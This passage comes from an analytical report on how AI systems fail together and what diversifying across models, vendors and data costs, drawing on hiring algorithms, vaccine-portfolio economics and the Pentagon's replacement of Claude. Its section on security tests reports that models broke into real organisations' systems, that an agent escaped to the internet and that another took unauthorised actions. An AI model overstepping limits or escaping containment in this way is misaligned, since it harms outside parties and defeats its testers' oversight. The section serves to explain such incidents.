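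Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them, as were 4% of those who applied to ten. If the decisions had been independent, with the average rejection rate of 42%, these figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. The observed rate was also higher than the researchers' own baseline, which allowed for some positions being stricter than others, for every number of applications.

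Even different algorithms relied on much of the same data. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for up to 330 days. Forty-two algorithms also served more than one employer, so an applicant rejected by one employer was certain to be rejected by another that used the same algorithm. These results fit the "component-sharing hypothesis", which predicts that systems with shared components will produce more uniform outcomes. Several of the same researchers had proposed it in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022).

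For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which other researchers had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The number of applicants rejected everywhere was about what would be expected if the companies had decided independently. This suggests that the single vendor caused the excess, but the two datasets differ in other ways. The experiment covered only entry-level jobs and recorded whether employers called applicants back, which happens later in hiring than an algorithm's recommendation.

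The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its algorithms. Every applicant received at least 52 recommendations, so no one was rejected by all the algorithms. But when the simulation limited applicants to algorithms linked to those they had actually faced, they needed 25 applications to reduce the chance of being rejected every time to below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

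The main weakness is that nobody measured how suitable the applicants were. Ten algorithms may all be right to reject an applicant who is a poor fit for all ten jobs. The study therefore shows that the algorithms' decisions are correlated, but not how many of them were errors. The same problem affects a simulation by Kim and colleagues, in which 20 firms used language models to rank applicants and each interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms had chosen at random.

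### Break-ins during security tests

In 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had entered the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests. These similar failures suggest that the three rival developers' models behave alike, though the tests also had much in common.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three incidents in July. In each one, the model had to break into a machine on a fictional network and find a hidden piece of information. It was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but Anthropic explained that a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The model then broke into a real organisation's systems. All three incidents involved the test environment of one outside company, Irregular. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by the same company when its Muse Spark model broke into another firm, according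 to Gold, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May, also during a test that Irregular ran, according to a report quoted by Willison (2026).

Much of the reason these incidents happened at several developers within a few months is that the developers shared a tester. The models had instructions to break into something, a false assurance that nothing was real, and a working internet connection. Even models with nothing else in common might have done the same.

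Other cases show that misconfiguration isn't the whole explanation. At OpenAI, an AI agent got onto the internet by itself through a previously unknown vulnerability, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and still took unauthorised actions, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges. But models differed in how far they overstepped. In a passage quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, Anthropic noted that only its most recent model recognised that a target was real and stopped without prompting, though it warned that the incidents were not a controlled comparison.

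The disclosures can't show how often each developer's model stops when there are signs that the target is real, because a list of break-ins leaves out the runs in which a connected model did no harm. Comparing those rates would require running each model many times in the same environment with the same signs. The disclosures are better evidence that the company testing the models can be a common cause of failure, which buyers rarely consider. If one firm's tests miss a defect, they may miss it in every model the firm examines, so a hospital with two suppliers could have two systems with the same undetected fault.

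### Which differences reduce the overlap

Kim and colleagues estimated how much various features of a pair of models affect how often the two agree when both are wrong. The table shows each feature's effect in percentage points, with the other features held fixed.

| Feature of the pair | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +2 | +7 |
| Same base architecture | No data | +8 |
| Both models well above average in accuracy (by one standard deviation) | +14 | +5 |

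Choosing a different developer helps only a little when the average agreement is 60% or 42%. On Helm, it matters far less than accuracy does. This is a problem for buyers, because two systems that are both good enough for a hospital are also likely to make similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues studied models built on Mamba, an alternative to the architecture behind most language models, and concluded that switching to it may not be enough to make errors more diverse.

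Using a different model is still much better than using the same model twice. Chen found an error correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from one model and 0.42 between answers from different models of similar accuracy. Three answers from one model were therefore worth about 1.2 independent answers, while three from different models were worth about 1.6. Choosing models from different developers helped less. In a separate comparison of 15 models, the average correlation was 0.53 within model families and 0.46 between them, and the gap almost disappeared on a harder test.

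Since the developer's name is a poor guide, a buyer may want to compare the models' behaviour directly. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) propose a way to do this without access to the models' internals. They gave 38 models the same 100 open-ended prompts, collected 50 answers to each prompt from each model, and compared the answers using file compression. Two texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. Tieman and Markou then repeated the comparison with the characters in scrambled order, to remove similarity that came only from using the same characters equally often.

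The pairs of models that differed most on this measure also shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. Agreement beyond chance fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the least similar. When pairs were compared by the meaning of their answers instead, the figures were almost identical, at 0.141 and 0.139. The relationship was in the same direction on all ten tests but was weak. After allowing for accuracy and meaning, the correlation was −0.22, so the measure accounts for only about 5% of the remaining variation between pairs. It could help a buyer draw up a shortlist, but Tieman and Markou haven't tested whether groups of models chosen this way are more reliable.

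None of these studies varied only the training data, so the evidence on its effect is mostly theoretical. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask whether a developer with one dataset can train several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case, and they find that the answer depends on where the errors come from.

Some errors come from gaps in the data. Suppose one loan applicant in 1,000 is a good borrower from a small group, and several lenders train their models on the same 1,000 past cases. There is a 37% chance that the data include no such borrower (0.999 to the power of 1,000). If so, every model may reject the group's members, and training more models on the same data won't help. Bringing the chance down to 1% takes about 4,600 cases, and 0.01% takes about 9,200. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in general, no training method can avoid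 this kind of need for more data.

Other errors come from chance in the training process, such as the random numbers that set a model's starting point. Retraining on the same data with new random numbers can help. Cohen and colleagues prove this for methods whose prediction for a given case rarely changes when the data sample changes but the random numbers stay the same. Suppose a single training run gets a case wrong with probability 5%, and swapping only the data sample changes the prediction 1% of the time. Then, for at least 90% of data samples, the chance that three runs on the same sample all get the case wrong is at most 0.8%.

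Such stability takes a lot of data, and Cohen and colleagues think that giving each model its own separate data is usually more practical. Even with a fixed amount of data, two models trained on separate halves can fail together less often than one model trained on all of it and used twice. The proofs cover yes-or-no decisions, and the result about halves also assumes that a perfect rule exists for the model to find. Cohen and colleagues leave models that share pretrained components, including most products built on foundation models, to future work.

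Human reviewers and rule-based checks may differ more from a language model than a second language model would. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* (2026) recommends adding both where feasible. Spiro cites typical error correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, well below the 0.77 between models, though those figures come from other studies. People and models may still share some errors. Before ChatGPT launched, Metaculus forecasters tended to be too optimistic about the same topics as the models later were, which suggests that the models learned those biases from human writing. That comparison covers only five topics.

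### What benchmarks can't show about rare failures

Benchmark results can be good evidence that two models are not independent, but they are much weaker evidence that two systems are independent enough to prevent a rare disaster. A benchmark counts every wrong answer equally, whether it would be harmless or fatal in real use. Its questions are usually deliberately hard, so errors mostly reflect the limits of what models know or can work out. A system that is right nearly all the time may instead fail because of a damaged input, a bad software update or a deliberate attack, and two models with different gaps in their knowledge could still share those weaknesses.

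A hospital can learn more by running both systems on its own past cases. For example, it might have 100,000 scans whose correct readings are known, and each system might fail on 1% of them. It should then find about ten shared failures if the systems fail independently and about 83 if the same scans are hard for both, a difference that is easy to detect.

The method stops working when failures are rare. If two systems each fail once in 10,000 scans and a tenth of those failures have a shared cause, they will fail together about 1,000 times as often as independent systems would. But the hospital should expect only one shared failure in its 100,000 scans, and there is a 37% chance that it will find none.

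## What governments learned from funding many vaccines at once

In 2020, governments had to decide how many Covid-19 vaccines to pay for before anyone knew which would work. Several candidates could fail for the same reason, such as a technology that didn't suit the virus, so the number of candidates was a poor guide to the chance of getting a vaccine. Economists estimated how likely each shared cause of failure was and used those estimates to calculate how many candidates were worth funding.

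AI regulators could use the same method, but only with care, because the vaccine programmes needed just one approach to work.

### Four levels of failure

Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing for a Pandemic*, assumed a vaccine candidate succeeds only if nothing goes wrong at any of four levels. The table shows the probabilities they used in August 2020, based on expert opinion and historical data.

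| Level | What could go wrong | Chance that nothing does |
|---|---|---|
| Any vaccine | Covid-19 proves as hard to vaccinate against as malaria | 0.9 |
| Platform (the general technology) | The technology doesn't work for this virus | 0.8 if established, 0.6 for RNA, 0.4 for DNA |
| Subcategory (a version of the platform) | One version of the technology doesn't work | 0.8 |
| Candidate | This product fails in trials or in manufacturing | 0.5 in phase 3 trials, 0.32 in phase 2, 0.23 in phase 1, 0.14 before human trials |

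Success here means more than passing trials. The manufacturer also has to reach large-scale production quickly.

A candidate on an established platform that has reached phase 3, the last and largest stage of trials before approval, succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.288. Two such candidates in the same subcategory share the first three levels and fail independently only at the candidate level, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.5²) = 0.432. If the two are on different platforms, they share only the first level. Each gets through the other three with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.32, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.9 × (1 − 0.68²) = 0.484.

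The same method gives the chance of at least one success for larger groups of phase 3 candidates on established platforms:

| Number of candidates | All in one subcategory | All on different platforms | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.288 | 0.288 | 0.288 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 0.484 | 0.493 |
| 3 | 0.504 | 0.617 | 0.639 |
| 4 | 0.540 | 0.708 | 0.743 |
| No limit | 0.576 | 0.900 | 1 |

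Three candidates on three different platforms are more likely to produce a working vaccine than any number of candidates in one subcategory. No portfolio can have more than a 90% chance of success, because there is a 10% chance that no vaccine works at all. The shared-failure fraction, which is the share of a candidate's failures with causes that would also defeat another candidate, is about 60% within a subcategory but only 14% across platforms.

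Choosing the candidates with the best individual odds doesn't give the best portfolio. D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues use the same model to choose four vaccines in *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations Beyond COVID Vaccines?* Of the four with the best odds, three used inactivated virus, an old technology, and one used a viral vector, a harmless virus that carries genetic instructions into cells. Together they had a 63.1% chance of at least one success. Replacing one of the inactivated-virus vaccines with an mRNA candidate raised this to 65.8%, even though the mRNA candidate's own chance was only 21.6%.

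That improvement is small compared with the gain from having four candidates instead of one, which more than doubles the chance of success. Even when everything above them works, half of phase 3 candidates fail for reasons of their own, so in this model even a very similar second candidate helps a good deal.

### How many candidates to fund

Manufacturers normally wait until a vaccine has passed its trials before building the capacity to produce it in bulk. Building that capacity during the trials lets vaccination start sooner, but the money is lost if the trials fail. Ahuja and colleagues calculated the benefit of building early enough to start vaccination three months sooner.

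The best portfolio for the United States had 27 vaccine candidates if the capacity to make one course (all the doses one person needs) a year cost $10. Of the 462 million courses a month it had capacity for, only 98 million could be expected to come from vaccines that worked. Nearly four-fifths of the capacity would probably go to waste, but the portfolio cost $170 per American and its expected benefit was $923. The best number of candidates fell to 18 at a price of $20 and to 12 at $40.

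For the world, the expected benefit was $137 per person and the cost was $37. Spending half as much would still have brought a benefit of $109 per person, so the first half of the budget returned about $6 for every dollar and the second half about $1.50. The first few candidates account for much of this difference. *Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics* (Athey, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) gives a list of candidates drawn from the same model. The best five have a 70.8% chance of at least one success, and the best 20 have an 87.3% chance, with the twentieth adding 0.2 percentage points.

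Whether such a small gain is worth paying for depends on what is at stake. For the same vaccines at the same price, Chile should have funded 12 candidates and the average low-income country only one or two, largely because the benefit included avoided economic losses, which were larger in richer countries. A regulator who used this method for AI would also get different numbers of systems for different uses, and would have no reason to expect a number near 27 for most of them.

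### Whether higher correlation calls for more candidates

The economists also report that countries should fund more vaccine candidates, an average of 13.6 rather than 8.8, when failures within a subcategory are more closely correlated. But in their calculation, the vaccines' chances of success seem to have risen along with the correlation. The result therefore may not support requiring more AI systems when a regulator finds that they make similar mistakes.

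Ahuja and colleagues doubled the probability of failure at the subcategory level and halved it at the candidate level, aiming to keep each vaccine's overall chance of success the same. Taken literally, these changes raise that chance. For a phase 3 candidate, the chance of getting through both levels rises from 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 to 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. For a candidate that hasn't started human trials, it triples, from 0.8 × 0.14 = 0.11 to 0.6 × 0.57 = 0.34. The published results fit this reading. Total capacity hardly changes, but expected capacity from working vaccines rises from 539 to 636 million courses a month. Countries buy more candidates at least partly because the candidates least likely to succeed now have a much better chance.

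Another of their calculations helps separate the two effects. Halving candidate-level failure alone raises the average number of candidates to 12.8, so most of the increase to 13.6 doesn't require extra correlation. The United States doesn't fit this pattern. Its number falls from 27 to 25 when candidate-level failure is halved, then rises to 30 when subcategory failure is doubled. But doubling subcategory failure lowers the chance of success as well as raising correlation, so the cause of the rise isn't clear even here.

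A cleaner test would hold each candidate's chance of success at 0.288. Suppose the probability that the subcategory works falls from 0.8 to 0.6, and the probability that a phase 3 candidate gets through the last level rises from 0.5 to 0.667. A second candidate in the same subcategory then raises the chance of at least one success by about 10 percentage points instead of 14. A second candidate on a different platform still adds about 20.

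When vaccine candidates are more likely to succeed or fail together, there is more reason to replace similar candidates with different ones. Whether the total number of candidates should also rise depends on how many different ones are available. If every candidate would fail together, a second one adds no protection. Athey and colleagues, some of whom worked on the original paper, later wrote that underestimating correlation would have made the recommended portfolios too large, which is the opposite of the earlier result.

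### Operation Warp Speed

The US government launched Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 to develop and produce 300 million doses of Covid-19 vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. Its budget was $18 billion by most accounts. The pandemic was expected to cost the United States about $26 billion a day, so ending it less than a day sooner could have justified the programme, according to D'Souza and colleagues.

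Officials chose six candidates, two on each of three platforms: mRNA, viral vectors and purified protein. They wanted to reduce the risk that a problem with one platform would leave the country without a vaccine, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by GAO, the US government's auditor. GAO classed viral vectors as a platform that no licensed vaccine had used, while Ahuja and colleagues gave them a probability of 0.8, the same as an established technology. Informed people can disagree about the judgements behind the probabilities in such a model.

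The programme did better than the model's probabilities implied. The two mRNA vaccines, from Pfizer and Moderna, finished their trials in ten months. By 2022, US regulators had authorised four of the six candidates and the European Union had authorised a fifth. Under the model, the chance of four or more successes was below 10%, even if all six candidates had already been in phase 3. However, the model's definition of success includes fast production at scale, and some of the authorised vaccines were difficult to produce that quickly. Pfizer and Moderna had contracts to deliver 200 million doses by the end of March 2021 but had released only about 64 million by the end of January.

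Ahuja and colleagues admitted that diversification "has so far not been critical", because so many candidates had worked. They thought this might have been luck, or that they might have underestimated the chance of success or the correlation between candidates. They also reasonably argued that nobody could have known in advance that so many would work. The good outcome doesn't show that diversifying was a waste of money, or that the country needed six candidates, let alone 27.

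Their strongest evidence that governments spent too little is about capacity, not diversity. If the United States had built as much capacity as the model recommended for just the three vaccines it was already buying from Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca, it could have vaccinated 70% of its population by March 2021 instead of July. They valued that earlier vaccination at $167 billion.

Diversity did help in another way. None of the four candidates with the best individual odds was an mRNA vaccine, and some scientists doubted that the technology would ever be practical. The two mRNA vaccines became the main ones in the United States, partly because some of the others had very rare side effects that led health authorities to restrict their use. Without mRNA, the country would probably still have had a vaccine, but it might have been worse.

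### Paying for attempts or for success

A government can pay for several approaches in two ways. Push funding covers a developer's costs in advance, whether or not it succeeds. Pull funding pays only for success, for example through a promise to buy any vaccine that regulators approve.

Pull funding gets expensive when the government wants to include firms that are unlikely to succeed. D'Souza and colleagues describe two firms that would each have to spend $1 billion, one with a 50% chance of success and the other with a 10% chance. The weaker firm will only take part if success pays $10 billion, since a 10% chance of $10 billion is worth the $1 billion it spends. If the government has to offer both firms the same terms, the stronger firm also gets $10 billion for success, though it would have taken part for $2 billion. The government would then expect to pay (0.5 + 0.1) × $10 billion = $6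 billion, while push funding would cost $2 billion. Pull funding would also cost $2 billion on average if the government could offer each firm its own price, but it often can't tell which firm is more likely to succeed.

Push funding pays firms whether or not they succeed, so they have little reason to control their costs or to stop when a project is going badly, and firms with no realistic chance of success may apply. Ahuja and colleagues therefore recommended paying about 85% of costs in advance and leaving firms to recover the rest through a bonus for success. In an example from Athey and colleagues, this mixture costs $53.2 billion for five candidates, compared with $50 billion for push funding alone. For 15 candidates it costs $177 billion, compared with $150 billion, because the bonus has to double to attract the least promising firm. The case for push funding is therefore stronger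 when a government wants to include more unusual approaches.

Warp Speed used both push and pull funding. All six companies had contracts to sell their vaccines if regulators authorised them, and all but Pfizer also got push funding.

Another difficulty with pull funding for AI systems is that somebody has to define success in advance. This was possible for the vaccine contracts because the disease was known and the regulator had standards for safety and effectiveness. A health ministry that promised to buy a scan-reading system as accurate as the leading one, but with different mistakes, would need a test for shared mistakes that developers accepted and couldn't easily game. As a compromise, the ministry could pay most of the costs in advance and hold back the rest until the developer showed, using past scans it hadn't seen, that the two systems rarely failed on the same scans.

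The vaccine economists also advised governments to pay for production capacity instead of doses. A company with an order for a fixed number of doses can earn just as much by filling it slowly from a small factory. Standby AI systems raise a similar problem. If a hospital pays only for what it uses, the supplier earns almost nothing in normal times and has little reason to reserve enough computing power for every customer to switch over at once.

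### Parallel research

Funding several approaches in parallel is an old idea in defence research. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a study of US Air Force policy written for the research organisation RAND, Nelson (1959) argued that it makes most sense when the technical advance sought is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the full system. The funder can then learn a lot from the early stages at little cost, and drop the weaker projects before the expensive stages begin.

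The alternative is to try one approach at a time. Suppose four approaches each cost $1 billion, take a year and have an independent 50% chance of success. Funding all four together costs $4 billion and gives a 94% chance of success within a year. Funding them one at a time and stopping at the first success gives the same 94% chance at an average cost of $1.9 billion, but it can take up to four years. Later projects can also learn from earlier ones. The extra $2.1 billion buys speed, which was worth far more than that in a pandemic. D'Souza and colleagues conclude that funding one approach at a time is usually better for less urgent problems.

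Nelson's conditions support parallel funding for some kinds of AI more than others. Small experimental models and applications built on existing models are cheap to try. A new foundation model fits the conditions less well, because its developer may have to pay for most of the training before anyone can tell how the full model behaves. Speed is also a weaker reason for parallel funding when several companies already sell models that can do the job. Public money would add most by funding a different approach that no company is working on, such as a checking system that learns from separate data and doesn't rely on a language model.

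Nelson was concerned with finding the best system, not with keeping several in use. The memorandum says it may even be worth fully developing several systems, testing them, and awarding a production contract for the one with the best combination of performance and cost.

### The four levels in AI

The levels of the vaccine model have rough counterparts in AI. The pairing below is only an analogy, and the vaccine probabilities don't apply to AI.

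| Vaccine level | AI counterpart | Example of a failure shared at that level |
|---|---|---|
| Any vaccine | Paradigm, such as large neural networks trained on human-made data | All such models mishandle a situation that people have never recorded |
| Platform | Training data and method | Models that learned from the same medical texts repeat the same error |
| Subcategory | Model family | Every version of one company's model misreads the same kind of image |
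| Candidate | Individual system | One hospital's instructions or database contain a mistake |

A regulator could use these levels to state how different two systems must be. For instance, a rule that requires only that the models come from two developers sets the difference at the level of the model family, even if the risk arises at another level.

Diversifying across broader categories seems to help much less in AI than in the vaccine model. In the vaccine model, the failures of two phase 3 candidates on established platforms have a correlation of 0.30 if they are in the same subcategory and 0.04 if they are on different platforms. Among the language models that Chen tested, the average error correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.46 between them. The figures aren't strictly comparable. The vaccine correlations follow from assumptions about what might happen to candidates that each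 succeed or fail once, while Chen's come from testing models on many questions, some of which are hard for all of them. Still, a regulator would be far too optimistic to assume that a different model family protects against shared errors as well as a different vaccine platform protects against shared failure.

AI systems also don't divide into separate branches, because different model families share layers such as training data and cloud services. The vaccine model assigns each candidate to one subcategory and each subcategory to one platform, which leaves out some dependencies that vaccines shared. GAO reports that officials had to list the critical supplies that all six Warp Speed candidates needed, and that manufacturers were waiting 4 to 12 weeks for items that had normally been ready to ship within a week. A shortage of those supplies could have delayed vaccines on every platform. For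 AI, a regulator would need a list of shared dependencies as well as a classification of models.

### Where the analogy fails

Vaccine trials show which candidates don't work before anyone depends on them. The Australian government had contracted for 51 million doses of a University of Queensland vaccine, but the project ended during trials because the vaccine caused false positives on HIV tests. Money was at risk, but no vaccination campaign was relying on the vaccine. Because trials screen out weak candidates, funding one can waste money but is unlikely to make the final result worse, which is why so many long shots can be worth funding in the model.

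Tests before deployment are a weaker filter for AI systems than for vaccines, because a rare fault can pass them and then appear in every organisation that runs the same version. Adding a weak AI system can also do harm while it's in use, for instance by helping to outvote a good one.

The vaccine model also assigns most of the value to the first vaccine that works, because it can be made in bulk and given to everybody. The model has no term for the risk of everyone then depending on that one product, so a regulator can't use it to estimate the value of keeping a second AI system in service.

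The response to rare side effects is a better parallel for how a standby AI system is supposed to work. The side effects came to light after some vaccines were already in use, and health authorities could restrict those vaccines because others were available. This was possible only because a second vaccine had been approved, manufactured and made ready to give to patients, not just funded as a laboratory project.

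Several products in use can still share a weakness that appears later. All six Warp Speed candidates trained the immune system to recognise the same part of the virus, its spike protein. Using three vaccine technologies protected the programme if one of them failed, but gave much less protection if the spike changed. Officials knew that mutations might cause new waves but chose not to fund vaccines with a second target. D'Souza and colleagues think this was defensible because a more ambitious design could have delayed the first doses.

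The programme's antibody drugs show how this can go wrong. Officials backed several and paid to manufacture them before trials had finished, but the virus evolved and the drugs soon became less effective. Similarly, a bank could choose two fraud detectors that performed well on last year's payments and made different mistakes. If both rely on the same sign of fraud, criminals who learn to avoid it will get past both.

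## What it costs to run several systems instead of one

The cost of a second AI system depends mostly on how much of it already exists. A hospital can rent an existing model as its second system with little preparation, but adapting that model to read scans and getting it approved takes far more work. Training a new model that shares little with the others is beyond any hospital's budget, so a government or a large company would have to pay for it. A rule that requires only "a second system" could mean a rented model, an adapted one or a new one.

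| What the buyer or funder does | Mostly fixed costs | Costs that grow with use |
|---|---|---|
| Rents a second existing model | Contract, security review, connection to existing software | Charges for each use |
| Adapts and certifies a second model for a critical use | New instructions and workflows, validation, approval, staff training | Charges for each use, checking by staff |
| Funds a new model that shares little with others | Researchers, data, training, safety testing | Computing power to run it, customer support |

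### Renting a second model

Developers usually charge for the amount of material a model processes, so the cost of adding a second system depends on what it is used for. Suppose a hospital spends $1 million a year on its main model. A standby with the same prices might handle 2% of the work so that staff know it still functions. This shifts $20,000 from the main supplier to the standby's supplier and barely changes the total bill. The hospital may also have to pay the standby's supplier to reserve enough computing capacity for a sudden switch. If the second model instead checks every case at the same prices, it adds another $1 million a year.

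Usage bills can get very large. An AI consultant quoted in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) said a client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. The story is second-hand and the case is extreme, but a firm with a large usage bill will care much more about paying twice for every answer than about signing a second contract.

A hospital could instead run an open-weight model, which anyone can download. This requires heavy spending on infrastructure, expertise and security, according to Verdantix's *Enterprise Software Vendors Should Heed Warning From Anthropic’s Usage Limit Reduction*. Most of that cost is the same whether the model reads ten scans a day or thousands, so the model is poor value as an idle backup.

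### Replacing Claude at the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense had to adapt and certify replacements for Claude in 2026, after designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On 3 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department and its contractors six months to stop using the company's models. Claude had been the first AI model approved for classified military networks, and many staff had built their work around it.

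A source close to Palantir, the defence software company that hosted Claude on those networks, called installing another model simple in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. But Palantir's Maven, a platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, relied on instructions and workflows built with Claude, and the company had to rebuild parts of the platform. Some staff went back to searching data by hand in Excel, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, said in the same article that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. He called the cost substantial but gave no figure.

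Most of the work took less time than that. The senior official Emil Michael told Vincent that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models by 10 September, and that Maven had moved months earlier (*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (Qué!, 2026) reports that the Pentagon finished more than a month after Hegseth's deadline. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, claimed that the change had no operational impact (Stan, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, 2026).

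Michael and Sankar both had reasons to make the switch sound easy. The department could also speed up its own approvals, which a hospital can't make its regulator do. The episode suggests that moving a critical function to another model takes months, even for a buyer with a lot of money and authority.

An organisation that prepares a second system in advance does much the same work as it would in an emergency, and then has to keep the system up to date. Michael thought the Pentagon should have prepared one, and called its reliance on a single model a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic.

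Validation is a fixed cost for each version of a model, so small users pay more per use. If validating a scan-reading model costs $300,000, that adds $3 a scan for a hospital that reads 100,000 scans before the next version arrives, but 30 cents a scan for a hospital group that reads a million. Validating a second system should cost less than validating the first, because the hospital can test both on the same past cases, which staff have to collect and label only once.

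### Training a new model

Nearly all the extra cost of a new foundation model is fixed. Developers rarely publish what a training run costs, but *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of the largest runs had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016, and projected that it would pass $1 billion by 2027.

A developer can spend much less by starting from an open-weight model, but the new model will probably make many of the same mistakes as the original. The more a funder wants the mistakes to differ, the less the developer can reuse. Separate training data may be the most expensive part, because somebody has to collect and check it.

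*Resilience by Design* (2026), a brief from the consultancy Bain, says companies don't need to own every layer of their AI systems to manage the risk of losing access. Bain advises companies on such decisions. Its advice is reasonable for outages, when a rented backup is often enough, but it doesn't help a buyer if every model on the market misreads the same scans.

### Lost economies of scale

Suppose one developer spends $1 billion to train a model that 100 million people use. Training then costs $10 per user. If two developers each spend $1 billion and divide the users equally, the cost rises to $20 per user. Buyers may also lose volume discounts. A hospital that pays $800,000 after a 20% discount would pay $1 million if it lost the discount by splitting its orders.

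Each developer also learns less from its system's use. If one system reads ten million scans a year, a fault that appears once in a million scans will appear about ten times a year. If two systems each read five million, a fault that rare in either system will appear only about five times a year, so its developer will need twice as long to gather the same evidence. Safety testers are also spread more thinly. A public institute with 20 testers can assign all of them to one system or ten to each of two, and ten may miss a fault that 20 would have found.

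Less testing and slower repair can cancel part of the benefit of diversity. If less testing raises each system's failure rate from 1% to 1.5%, and a tenth of the failures are shared, the chance that both systems fail together rises from 0.11% to 0.17%. That is still about a sixth of the 1% failure rate of a single well-tested system. But if a sector's hospitals are divided between the two systems, with each hospital using only one, every hospital's failure rate rises by half.

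### A weaker second system

Amazon's Ergo, an open-weight model released on 1 December 2026, shows how much performance a buyer might give up. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85% at ten times the cost. Other tests might show a different gap.

If an attempt costs $1 with Opus and 10 cents with Ergo, each passed task costs $1.18 with Opus and 15 cents with Ergo. But Ergo fails on 35% of tasks and Opus on 15%. If each failure costs *c* dollars to find and fix, the expected cost of a task is 1 + 0.15*c* with Opus and 0.10 + 0.35*c* with Ergo. The two costs are equal when *c* is $4.50. Above that, Ergo costs more overall, and in a critical use a failure will usually cost far more than a few dollars.

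How much the gap matters depends on the second system's job. If Ergo stood in for Opus during a 19-day suspension, the pass rate over the whole year would fall from 85% to 84%. With no standby, only about 81% of the year's tasks would get done correctly. If half the organisations in a sector had to use Ergo permanently, the sector's average would fall to 75%.

A weak model also makes a poor checker. With these pass rates, exactly one of the two models would be right on at least 20% of tasks, and on about 40% if their failures were independent. At the 20% minimum, Ergo fails every task that Opus fails, so Opus is right in all of these cases and Ergo's disagreement is a false alarm.

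A buyer can narrow the accuracy gap between its systems by paying for a second leading model. However, Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models more often choose the same wrong answers, so the buyer may also lose some diversity.

### New problems from a second system

Every added system brings more code, accounts and connections to sensitive records, and an attacker only has to get through one system to steal them. If two systems each have an independent 2% chance of a breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach is about 4%. A second system can also make fraud harder. If a bank pays out only when two systems agree, a fraudster has to deceive both.

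The software that switches between systems can fail too. If each of two systems is down 1% of the time and their outages are independent, both are down at once 0.01% of the time. Switching software that is down 0.1% of the time would then cause ten times as much downtime as the two systems failing together. If many hospitals buy the same switching software, it becomes a new component they all share.

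Conflicting outputs take up staff time. If one system fails on 1% of scans and the other independently fails on 5%, staff have to settle 5,900 disagreements per 100,000 scans, about three times as many as if both failed on 1%. At ten minutes per disagreement, the work takes about 980 hours, compared with 330 if both failed on 1%.

Staff also have to learn how each system goes wrong. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that she worried about people checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made new ones. The danger is probably greatest with a standby system, because staff rarely use it but have to depend on it in an emergency.

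### What companies report about switching

Two 2026 surveys, one from Zapier and one from IBM, asked executives how hard it would be to change AI suppliers. Both companies profit if the answers are worrying, because Zapier sells software that connects applications and lets customers swap one AI model for another, and IBM sells cloud and AI services that it promotes as flexible.

Zapier surveyed 542 US executives and decision-makers in January and February. *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core* (Flanigan, 2026) reports that 89% thought they could switch AI vendors within four weeks, and 13% thought they could do so in a day. Two-thirds had already tried to move between AI platforms. Of those, 42% described a smooth transition, while for the other 58% the move either failed or took significantly more effort than expected. Zapier combined those two outcomes, so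 the survey doesn't show how many attempts failed.

In IBM's *Limited Control and Rising Dependencies Leave Enterprises Exposed* (2026), 71% of 1,000 senior executives in 16 countries said that switching their main AI supplier or model would be difficult, and 81% said that a seven-day outage would cause severe or critical disruption. The 71% can be consistent with Zapier's 89%, since a switch can be difficult and still take less than a month. But a month is much longer than the seven-day outage that most of IBM's respondents said would be so disruptive.

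Many companies already use several AI suppliers without having planned for resilience. In IBM's survey, 73% described their AI as intentionally multi-vendor, but the main reasons were separate decisions by business units and the needs of different countries. If one department uses Claude and another uses Gemini, neither has a backup unless someone has prepared each model to do the other department's work. In the same survey, 91% said they didn't fully understand what their AI depended on.

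IBM also reports that 72% of the executives it surveyed would accept a 20% cost increase in return for more flexibility. This is weak evidence of what they would pay, because answering a survey doesn't commit them to spending anything. Both companies ran their surveys before the June 2026 suspension, which may have changed some respondents' views.

### Whether competition recovers the cost

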